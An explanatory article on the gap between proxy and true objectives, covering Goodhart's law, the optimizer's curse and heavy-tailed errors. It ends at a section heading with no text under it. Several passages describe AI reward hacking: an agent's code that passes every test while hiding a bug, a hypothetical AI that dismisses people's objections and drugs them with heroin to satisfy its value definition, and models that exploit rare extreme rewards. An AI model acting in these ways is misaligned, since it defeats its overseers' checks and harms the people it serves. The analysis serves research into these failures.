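# Proxy objectives and true objectives: economic models of the gap between what is specified and what is intended

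## What are a proxy objective and a true objective, and why do they come apart?

People who delegate work usually cannot reward exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure. The true objective is what they want, and the proxy objective is the measurable quantity that stands in for it. The two often move together at first, which is why the proxy seemed a sensible choice. Economists, management scholars and AI researchers have all tried to explain when and why the two stop moving together.

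An education ministry, for example, wants pupils to gain knowledge and skills. It cannot observe these directly in thousands of classrooms, so it judges each school by its pupils' scores on a standardised test. Better teaching raises the scores, but so does drilling pupils on the types of question that come up every year, which may teach them little else. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, lists this goal and its proxy alongside similar pairs, such as patient health and patient numbers in medicine, or relevant research and publication counts in science.

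The AI case looks similar. A company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to make a program faster, and accepts the result if it passes a set of tests. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a possible failure in which the new code is sophisticated, passes every test supplied and does very well on the speed benchmark, but contains a subtle bug that appears only on an untested input.

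The ministry and the company are principals, the parties that delegate a task. The school and the coding agent are agents, the parties that carry it out. The true objective, written V, gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the principal wants it. The proxy, written P, gives each outcome the number that the principal measures and rewards. The error is the part of P that does not reflect V, and in the simplest model it is just the difference:

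P = V + error

If a school's pupils have learned enough to deserve 60 points but score 68, the error is 8 points. It might come from a lucky choice of questions, practice in exam technique, or cheating. Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects or changes outcomes to raise P. A ministry that closes the lowest-scoring tenth of its schools applies more pressure than one that only publishes the scores. A company applies more pressure if it has its agent write a hundred versions of a program and keeps the highest-scoring one than if it takes the first version.

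Writing V as a single number assumes that the principal's goals are consistent, which they often aren't. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists what people hope education will do: prepare pupils for academic work and the job market, make their lives satisfying, encourage their curiosity, and produce informed citizens. These aims are hard to measure and often conflict. When committee members want incompatible things, there may be no measure that correlates even loosely with what all of them want. Most of the formal models avoid this difficulty by taking V as given.

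### Training an AI system on a reward

A proxy affects a human agent through pay, promotion or the threat of closure, and an AI system through training. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pre-training, developers adjust the parameters to make the model better at predicting text. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust them further to make its outputs match example answers.

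The next stage, reinforcement learning, matters most here. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is P. For code, it can be the share of tests that the program passes. For a task with no automatic check, such as giving helpful advice, developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

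This procedure does not use V. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the usual guarantees of learning theory concern new examples from the same source, scored in the same way. A model could reach the best possible average score and still violate an important requirement, because the score barely penalises the violation or because the situations where the requirement matters are rare in the data. More data of the same kind and a better training algorithm would not fix that failure.

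Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on P by means that fail V. It does not require intent to deceive. The bug in the coding example could come from code that exploits a weakness in the tests or from code that fails to work beyond them. The company cannot tell which if it sees only that every test passed.

### Why anyone uses a proxy

People use proxies mainly because decisions require a ranking. To choose which school to expand or which researcher to hire, someone has to place the options on a single scale, and Braganza treats the proxy as the best scale people can build within practical limits.

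Time is one of those limits. The effects of schooling on a person's life take decades to appear, but budgets are set every year. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate, but they have to decide on the paper before anyone knows. Money is another limit, because a test can contain only so many questions and a journal can ask only so many reviewers. Under these constraints, people tend to measure what is readily available. Manheim observes that "easy to measure is rarely the same as important", and gives the example of programmers, whose lines of code are much easier to count than the quality of their work is to measure. Similarly, the inventor of the h-index, a widely used score for scientists, recommended it partly because anyone could get it from an existing citation database.

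Nobody knows how to express some true objectives fully as a formula. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that should "drive safely and comfortably". A natural proxy is to imitate human drivers, so training rewards the model for giving high probability to the path a human took. On a wide road, people drift a little to the left or right, and a model gains a small amount of score on every such stretch by matching the spread of their positions. Dangerous obstacles are rare, so a model that gives a 50% chance to hitting one and a 50% chance to steering round it loses very little score in total. A model can therefore score better overall than another and still be catastrophically worse at avoiding dangerous obstacles, which matters most.

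People also choose proxies for computational convenience. Engineers training a program to sort items into two classes want it to make few mistakes, but the number of mistakes is awkward to minimise directly, so they often minimise a related quantity, the hinge loss.

P and V coincide in some tasks, such as proving a precisely stated theorem when a sound proof checker decides whether the proof is valid. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that this does not hold for every reward used in mathematical training. The example shows that the gap comes from limits on what people can specify and verify, and these limits are much less severe in some domains than in others.

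### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the problem began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that around 1970, as an economist at the Bank of England, he estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping the direct limits on bank lending that had been in force more or less since 1939, because if the relationship held, it could control the quantity of money with interest rates alone.

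The new system began in 1971, and within about two years the equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, had broken down. Broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted from incomes and interest rates. Goodhart argues that the new rules changed how banks behaved. Free to compete, they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. The equation for a narrower measure of money stayed stable through 1973. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

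Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). When he repeated the line in 1997, he omitted "tend to". The qualifier is worth keeping because plenty of measures survive some pressure.

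The social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from evaluating public programmes, and Manheim thinks Campbell probably reached it first. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on gains in test scores taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Goodhart's law describes a relationship that fails when policy relies on it. Campbell's law also covers the role of people with a stake in the measure, and the damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure itself.

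Steven Kerr's article for managers also appeared in 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), gives examples ranging from universities, which hope for good teaching but reward publications, to an American insurance company that tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims. The company counted complaints and returned cheques. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The measure missed overpayments from the day the company adopted it, so its failure did not depend on the collapse of a stable relationship.

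Kerr also allows that some principals are getting what they want, whatever they say in public. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, go further and argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that looks misdirected may be deliberate. This makes the gap hard to measure from outside, because V is what the principal wants, and a mission statement is weak evidence of that.

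The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), which is about the audit of British universities, and condenses a formulation by Keith Hoskin. The sentence is too strong, because read literally it implies that no exam or sales target is a good measure. Braganza accepts the law but holds that societies frequently cannot do without proxies and should study how they fail.

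### Lost opportunity, waste and harm

The harm from a gap depends on both the final value of V and the resources used to reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school starts at V = 60 and gains ten extra hours of lessons a week. If it used all ten hours for good teaching, V would rise to 75.

If the test leads teachers to spend some of those hours on exam technique, V might reach 68, which is better than before but 7 points below what was possible. If teachers spend all ten hours on technique that teaches nothing, the scores go up, V stays at 60, and the school has wasted the hours. If they also cut history lessons because the test does not cover history, V might fall to 55. In that case the test harms the pupils, who would have done better without it.

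Over-optimisation, a separate idea, means raising P past the point at which V starts to fall. Suppose V rises from 60 to 70 as the pressure increases, then falls to 66. The ministry has over-optimised, because it should have stopped when V reached 70, but V is still higher than it was at the start. A fall in V from its peak is therefore not by itself evidence that optimising the proxy was worse than doing nothing.

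### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which optimisation can break the link between P and V.

- Regressional: choosing outcomes with a high P also means choosing outcomes with a high error. Height goes with skill at basketball, but, as Manheim notes, the best few players among the very tall are unlikely to be the tallest.
- Extremal: strong selection pushes P into a range where the old relationship with V no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so the highest readings understate the damage to expect.
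- Causal: the principal's own intervention changes the relationship. A planner who uses a map of wind speeds to site a great many windmills in one area may slow the wind there enough to make the map wrong.
- Adversarial: another party, with goals of its own, acts on the measure. In a story about colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

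The four mechanisms need different remedies. Better data can fix some extremal failures, where the principal fitted too simple a rule to too narrow a range of cases, but it cannot eliminate the regressional effect, which arises with any inexact measure even if everyone is honest. In its basic form, the regressional effect is also the mildest of the four. If the error is ordinary random noise, outcomes with a high P still have a higher V than average, though not as high as P suggests, so the principal is disappointed but not harmed.

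In practice they mix. A school at the top of a league table may owe its place partly to good teaching, partly to a lucky year and partly to drilling, and the ministry can't tell from the table alone how much each contributed.

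## How can the link from proxy to outcome be modelled as a random variable?

A test score can overstate what a pupil knows by an amount that nobody can predict. The simplest formal models treat the gap between P and V as a random variable, a quantity whose spread of possible values is known but whose value in a particular case is not. They leave out people's motives and focus on how much V a principal should expect after choosing by P. Three such models differ in whether the randomness is in the measure, the outcome or the effect of the principal's action.

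### What the randomness stands for

Measurement error is the most familiar source of randomness in the link. A pupil who sits a test of forty questions would have got a slightly different score on another forty. The same is true of an AI system that developers score on a few dozen test cases.

Situations also vary, so a teaching method that worked in one school may do less in the next, even if the ministry measured the first school perfectly. In an AI example from Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), small changes in the wording of an instruction can alter how often a model responds in a misaligned way, so a company that has tested one wording cannot be sure about another.

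The randomness can also describe the designer's ignorance, even if nothing in the world is random. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), the designer has to choose rewards without knowing what an AI agent prefers or what it can do. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) has a milder version, in which each developer tries to build a system that shares the user's aims but misses by a random amount. If these errors are independent and average zero, the average of many systems comes close to what the user wants, but an error shared by all the developers would not average out.

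The interpretation matters when someone looks for a remedy. More test questions reduce measurement error, but they do nothing about differences between schools.

### A noisy measure

The first model is the one already introduced:

P = V + error

The error averages zero and is independent of V, so a good school is no more likely to be lucky than a bad one. Manheim and Garrabrant use this model, with a normally distributed error, for their regressional effect, which they consider the most fundamental of their four mechanisms.

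Suppose a ministry's schools have an average V of 60 with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 4, and the test adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. One school scores 70. The expected value of V given the score, written E[V | P], is

E[V | P] = average + k × (P − average)

k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The derivation is short. The best straight-line prediction of V from P has a slope equal to the covariance of V and P, a measure of how far they move together, divided by the variance of P. Because the error is independent of V, the covariance of V with V + error is just var(V), and the variance of P is var(V) + var(error). Dividing one by the other gives k. If V and the error are both normal, the straight line is exactly right, and otherwise it is the best linear approximation.

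For these schools k is 16/25, or 0.64, so the school that scored 70 has an expected V of 66.4, and a school that scored 50 has an expected V of 53.6. If the ministry tests the same schools again, and luck on the second test is independent of luck on the first, the top schools will on average score lower and the bottom ones higher, even if none has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the ministry had sent inspectors to the worst schools between the tests, it could easily credit the inspectors with the rise.

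The model also shows what happens as a principal selects harder. Let V and the error both be standard normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then k is one half, and P has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 proxy scores averages 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.55. Half of that is luck. The chosen candidate is therefore worth 1.77 on average, while the truly best of the hundred is worth 2.51. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives these averages:

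| Candidates | P of the top scorer | V of the top scorer | V of the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The principal's disappointment grows down the table, as the difference between P and V rises from 1.09 to 2.72, but V never falls. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the split in general terms, with a fixed share k of the gain in P being genuine and the rest waste, however many candidates there are. When the number of candidates, N, is large, the gain grows very slowly, roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N). Improving the measure can therefore be a better use of effort than adding candidates. Halving the standard deviation of the error raises the value of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24, nearly as much as searching through ten times as many candidates.

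Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the statistical model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model wrote four new versions of its instruction and scored them on a small set of test items. The loop kept the top-scoring version if it beat the current one. In some runs, the researchers also scored every version on 600 items not used for selection, which gave them a good estimate of V. They compared the share of the winner's apparent advantage that was real with the share the statistical model predicts. The version that assumes normal distributions was off by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It overstated how reliable the scores were where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

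In a further study, planned in writing before the first run, the final score on the selection items exceeded accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. The formula predicts this direction because measuring on more items reduces error, but its derivation does not cover loops that reuse the same items every round.

In the table, the top scorer is the best choice in expectation among the candidates, but these experiments show that it may still be worse than what the principal already has. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions improved on the current instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewrites lower accuracy by 2 points on average, and that the standard deviation is 2 points for their true effects and 4 points for the measurement error. Then k is 0.2. A rewrite that appears to gain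 8 points scores 10 points above the average rewrite, but only 2 of those points are expected to be real, so its expected true gain is zero. A loop that accepts every apparent gain will therefore accept many harmful changes.

The actual results were mixed. In sorting questions by type, loops that selected on 16 items still made a real gain of about 14 points. In sorting bank customers' queries, their scores on the selection items rose by 12.5 points, but their real accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, well within the margin of error.

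### A noisy outcome

The error can also sit on the other side of the equation:

V = P + error

Here the error is independent of P. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for both directions and illustrate this one with height and wind speed. An engineer choosing a hill for a wind turbine can measure its height exactly, but the wind at the top depends on the height and on other things the engineer does not know.

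If P is on the right scale, E[V | P] equals P, with no shrinkage. If P and the error are both standard normal, the candidate with the highest P out of 100 has an average P and an average V of 2.51. Its V scatters around its P with a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the highest V has an average V of 3.55, but nobody could know from P which candidate that is.

Choosing the candidate with the highest P is therefore right on average, and the only downside for the principal is some risk. Since every candidate carries the same amount of risk, even a risk-averse principal should choose the one with the highest P.

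The same joint distribution of P and V can often fit either equation after P is rescaled. The choice depends on how far P has already been adjusted for luck. A raw test score is a noisy measure, while a careful forecast fits the noisy-outcome equation because the forecaster has already discounted the evidence for its unreliability. A ministry can convert raw scores into forecasts by replacing each school's score with E[V | P]. The school that scored 70 is then ranked at 66.4, the average V for schools with that score.

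### An uncertain effect

In the third model P is something the principal sets, such as a dose or an interest rate, and the uncertainty concerns how strongly it works:

V = θP

The true outcome V can be modelled as θP, where P is the proxy and θ is a random multiplier with mean m and standard deviation s. For a given P, V has mean mP and variance s²P², so doubling P quadruples the variance. If random noise were added to the outcome instead, the variance would be the same at every level of P.

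A principal who only wants as much V as possible on average should still push P as high as it will go, provided m is positive. Caution requires some reason to dislike a wide spread of outcomes. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, supplied the best-known one, which is that a policymaker often wants to hit a target. Too much inflation is bad and so is too little. (Strictly, V in this example is the outcome, and the policymaker's true objective is to keep it close to the target.)

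Take a target of 10, an average θ of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the loss is the square of the distance from the target, the expected loss is

(10 − P)² + 0.25P²

The obvious setting is P = 10, which hits the target on average. Its expected loss is 25, all of it from the variance. At P = 8 the policymaker falls short by 2 on average, which costs 4, but the variance costs only 16, for a total of 20. At P = 6 the total is back to 25. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, derives the general rule, which in this notation is

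best P = target × m / (m² + s²)

With these numbers, that is 10/1.25, or 8. Stopping short helps because a small average miss is almost nothing once squared, while a smaller P reduces the variance straight away.

The result depends on where the uncertainty enters. Barlevy points out that a random shock added to the outcome, however large, gives the policymaker no reason to move away from 10. Such a shock adds the same amount to the expected loss at every setting.

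Central bankers have taken Brainard's advice seriously. The Banque de France quotes former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, finds the same logic in the late 1990s, when US Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan kept persuading colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates. Inflation fell and employment grew.

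But the rule has exceptions. Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, adds that a financial crisis or uncertainty about how long inflation will persist tends to justify a stronger response. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, accept Brainard's principle as wise in general but argue that it makes central banks too cautious because it takes the private sector's expectations as given.

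### The optimizer's curse

The noisy measure also applies to business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of each option and an executive takes the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the executive should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. They considered three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the executive is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about 2. Choosing the highest estimate favours options whose value has been overestimated, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of options.

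Economists knew a related effect from auctions, which they call the winner's curse. If an item is worth $10 to everyone and each bidder estimates its value with some error, the winner has probably overestimated it.

The curse weakens as the true values of the three options move apart. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler reported that with gaps of one standard deviation of the estimates, the average disappointment is 0.54, more than double the figure they had first printed, and the executive picks the right option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the executive almost always picks correctly.

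In a 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse affects the estimate of what the choice will deliver. The name can mislead people into thinking that the executive has chosen badly, but if all the options are equally hard to estimate, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The executive should not budget as if that estimate were accurate, though.

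Unequal errors change that. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes ten options. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad options, so the executive who chooses it expects a large gain and loses $20.

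Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the executive writes down a prior, a distribution of what options of this sort are usually worth. The executive then combines the prior with each estimate, giving more weight to more reliable estimates, and ranks the options by the results. When the prior and the estimation errors are normally distributed, this is the shrinkage formula again, with a separate k for each option.

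Applying this correction to the ten options reverses the decision. Their true values average −5 with a standard deviation of 15, so suppose the executive's prior is normal with that mean and standard deviation. A typical highest estimate among the bad options is 96, which shrinks to −2.8 because its k is 225/10,225, or about 0.02. A typical highest estimate among the good options is 12, which only falls to 11.7 because its k is 0.98. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an AI system for improving prompts, applies the same correction to the estimated effects of the changes the system adopted. The estimates shrink substantially because the noise exceeded the spread of the true effects.

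A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that quotes Smith and Winkler at length, points to the passage explaining why the correction works. The original estimates are unbiased given the true values, but when choosing, the executive knows the estimates and not the true values. The corrected figures are unbiased given the estimates. In the terms used above, the correction turns a noisy measure into a forecast whose error is independent of the forecast.

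Other readers of the essay asked where the prior should come from. Hu and Tang built a Bayesian acceptance rule with a prior from pilot runs. Over whole runs with 16 selection items, the rule ended about 2 points below the naive rule of accepting any apparent gain, though the difference could have been chance. It did clearly worse on a set of school mathematics problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run. A simpler step worked better for reporting gains. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

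### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, coined the term Goodhart's curse for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. According to Arbital, a powerful agent that maximises P will tend to find outcomes where P is higher than V, just as the executive tends to find the overestimated options. This happens even if the agent is not hostile and does not care about the error, because large errors are most likely among outcomes with a very high P. A method that improves a plan through many small adjustments, rather than comparing options one by one, will also favour errors that raise P above V.

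Yudkowsky's argument extends Smith and Winkler's to cases where the goal itself may be wrongly defined. Their executive has an uncertain estimate of an undisputed value, and a longer study would reduce the error. Arbital distinguishes between V, the formal target the designers wrote to capture it, and the AI's current estimate of that target. As the AI learns, its estimate of the target improves, but any difference between the target and V remains.

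Arbital's example is an AI whose designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI is unsure what the definition implies, so it treats people's objections as evidence. This uncertainty protects people from a bad definition until the AI examines a brain in detail and concludes that giving people heroin satisfies the definition best. It then ignores their objections because it learns nothing new from them.

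The Bayesian remedy has a similar weakness because it depends on accurate figures for the prior and the size of the errors. In the ten-option example, if the executive had wrongly believed that the wild estimates were as precise as the others, the formula would have reduced the estimate of 96 only to 94. A search over very many options is likely to include some whose assumed error is far too small.

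This shows that strong optimisation finds errors, but not that V ends up low. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and credits Scott Garrabrant with a case where it does little damage. If P and V are normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest P is still the best way to get a high V, and will probably get a very high one. For example, half the score of the best of 10,000 candidates in the table above is error, but that candidate is still worth much more than the best of 100. Predicting harm from Yudkowsky's argument requires a further premise about where the large errors lie.

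### When the error depends on what is selected

Randomness alone does not make a proxy fail, and a small change to the noisy measure shows what can. Drop the assumption that the error is independent of V. The slope that predicts V from P becomes

(var(V) + cov(V, error)) / var(P)

where cov is the covariance. Let V have a standard deviation of 1 and the error one of 2. If they are independent, the slope is 0.2, and the best of 100 candidates by proxy is worth 1.12 on average. That is a poor measure, but using it beats choosing at random.

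Suppose the standard deviations of V and the error stay the same, but their correlation changes to −0.75. This might happen if the schools that drill pupils hardest for the test also teach them least. The slope becomes −0.25, and the best of 100 by proxy has an expected V of −0.89, which is worse than a random pick.

A ministry could catch this failure by checking old scores against a better measure of learning, because higher scores go with less learning at every level of P. Past data are less useful when the problem appears only at extreme scores, or only after schools learn how the ministry will judge them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) illustrates the first problem with an example of over-optimisation under heavy-tailed errors.

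## When does selecting harder on a noisy proxy stop helping or do harm?

With normal, independent errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates is worth more on average than the highest-scoring of 100. But if errors become rare slowly enough as they get larger, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and a principal who selects harder gains nothing or loses what milder selection had gained.

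### What an extreme score means

Suppose V is standard normal and the error follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much thicker tails. V exceeds 5 about 3 times in 10 million. The error exceeds 5 about 8 times in 1,000, or about 27,000 times as often. A score far above 5 therefore almost always results from a large error.

The error in this example also has a wider spread than V, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, but the spread alone does not explain the result. A normal error with the same standard deviation behaves quite differently:

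| Score P | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With the normal error, each extra point of P adds a quarter of a point to expected V. With the Student-t error, expected V peaks at about 1, at scores a little above 3, and then falls towards 0, the average for a randomly picked candidate. About one candidate in 7,000 scores above 20 with the Student-t error, while practically none do with the normal error.

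A score of 10 can come, for example, from a V of 5 and an error of 5, or from a V of 0 and an error of 10. If V and the error are both standard normal, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because each further unit of a normal variable is much rarer than the one before. With the Student-t error, the second is about 20,000 times as likely as the first.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws are the standard example. For the Student-t error, once x is large, doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by about eight.

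### Benign, weak and strong regimes

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens to V for several pairs of distributions. For most pairs, they kept the noisy measure with an independent error and calculated the expected V among the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks.

In one case, V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential. As selection gets harder, V first rises, then stays level while P keeps climbing. Once an exponential error passes a threshold, its expected overshoot is the same whatever the threshold was, so raising the threshold further gives no more information about V.

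With a power-law error, the average V of the selected candidates rises as selection gets harder, then falls back to 0.5, its average without any selection. Among the top scorers, a higher P goes with a lower V. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to x^−2.5, and the principal accepts scores of at least 10. A candidate with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors that large average 16.7. A candidate with V = 1 needs an error of only 9, and errors of at least 9 average 15. Among the candidates who pass, those with V = 0 therefore score 16.7 on average, while those with V = 1 score 16.

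Majka and El-Mhamdi classify such outcomes by where V ends up. Apart from the case where P stays informative throughout, they define three regimes:

| Regime | V as selection on P gets harder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reaches its highest possible value, although P says less and less about V among the top scorers | Normal V, independent normal error |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | V between 0 and 1, independent power-law error |
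| Strong | Falls to its lowest possible value | Exponential V, with the largest errors where V is smallest |

The 2024 paper uses "strong" more broadly, for any case where P and V become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so it applies the term to the power-law example. Under the later definitions, both the power-law and Student-t examples are weak.

An independent error cannot produce the strong regime defined in the table. At any threshold, a candidate with a higher V needs less luck to pass, so the candidates who pass cannot have a lower average V than the whole pool. Heavy tails alone can make selection useless, but not worse for the principal than a random pick.

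How selective the principal can be before harm begins varies widely. For a bounded V with a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, that if P and V have a correlation of 0.99 across all candidates, selecting less than about the top 14% may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In another of their examples, where V also follows a power law but has a thinner tail than the error, harm appeared only when the principal selected fewer than about one in 4 million candidates.

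With a log-normal error, their numerical results suggest that V rises, falls and then rises again as selection gets stronger, although they could not prove it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which V changes direction at most once.

### When the worst candidates have the largest errors

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong regime, the error depends on V. V is exponentially distributed with an average of 1. In the simplest version, the error is 1 plus an exponentially distributed amount whose average is 1/V. A candidate with V = 2 has an average error of 1.5, while one with V = 0.01 has an average error of 101. Over the whole pool, the chance of an error above x is 1/x, which is a very heavy tail.

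Almost every candidate with a very high score in this pool has a V close to zero. Among candidates who score above a high threshold m, the average V is about 1/m. A principal who accepts only scores above 20 gets an average V of about 0.05, compared with 1 from picking at random.

The paper then gives the error a thinner tail and finds that V falls faster as the threshold m rises. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the average V of those who pass is about 1/m², or 0.0025 at a threshold of 20. V falls faster because far fewer candidates pass a given threshold when the tail is thinner. If the principal instead takes the same fraction of candidates in both versions, the average V is the same, at about 0.0025 for the top one in 400. The damage therefore comes from the link between low V and large errors rather than from the heaviness of the tail.

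Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when V and the error are normal, the regime stays benign even if the two are dependent, as long as V varies more than the error. The earlier case, in which the schools that drill hardest teach least, does not meet this condition. The error there varied twice as much as V, and even mild selection did harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which expected V falls without limit as selection gets stronger. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is thicker where V is lower. Checking the error's mean and variance at each level of V would therefore not reveal the problem.

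Feedback is one way such errors might arise in practice. The same paper simulates a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what the user wants, an effect that the designers' measure underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this result suggestive rather than compelling because they chose the simulation's rules.

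### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Unlike picking the best of a batch, training an AI system on a reward changes how often the model produces each output. Developers use the KL penalty hoping to keep the model where the reward is still accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that if the base model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there are always models with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

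The proof relies on raising the probability of a few extreme outputs. Suppose the base model's scores follow the Student-t distribution above, so that about one output in a billion scores over 1,000. A modified model produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. These outputs average 1,500, so the average score rises by 15, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.15. If the modified model instead produces outputs scoring over one million, but only once in 100,000 outputs, the average score again rises by 15, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. If the base model's scores were normal with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 37.5.

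V barely changes in the heavy-tailed example. Kwa and colleagues show that if V is light-tailed, its average can move only slightly when the KL divergence is small. The model therefore gets a huge reward but is no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although V falls only to its starting level.

The conclusion reverses if V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Loosening the penalty then raises V without limit. This result also depends on independence. In a counterexample from the same paper, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but nearly all extreme scores come from candidates with V between −1 and 1, so the average V among them never exceeds 1.

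The theorem shows that useless high-scoring models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the score and the KL divergence grow, and V may grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because training can then raise the average score by making rare exploits more extreme. A real model has a finite number of possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem matters in practice only if that maximum is very high.

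Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the prediction by thickening a reward's tail. They raised each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign, and trained a small language model with a KL penalty. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for V. With the altered rewards, the training score generally kept rising as the language model drifted, while the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed.

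Their alteration did not change the ranking of any two answers, so a principal who takes the top scorer would choose the same answers before and after it. The size of extreme scores matters in training, which responds to averages, but selection depends only on the order of the scores. We therefore cannot tell from the tail of P alone how selection affects V.

### What measurements of reward models show

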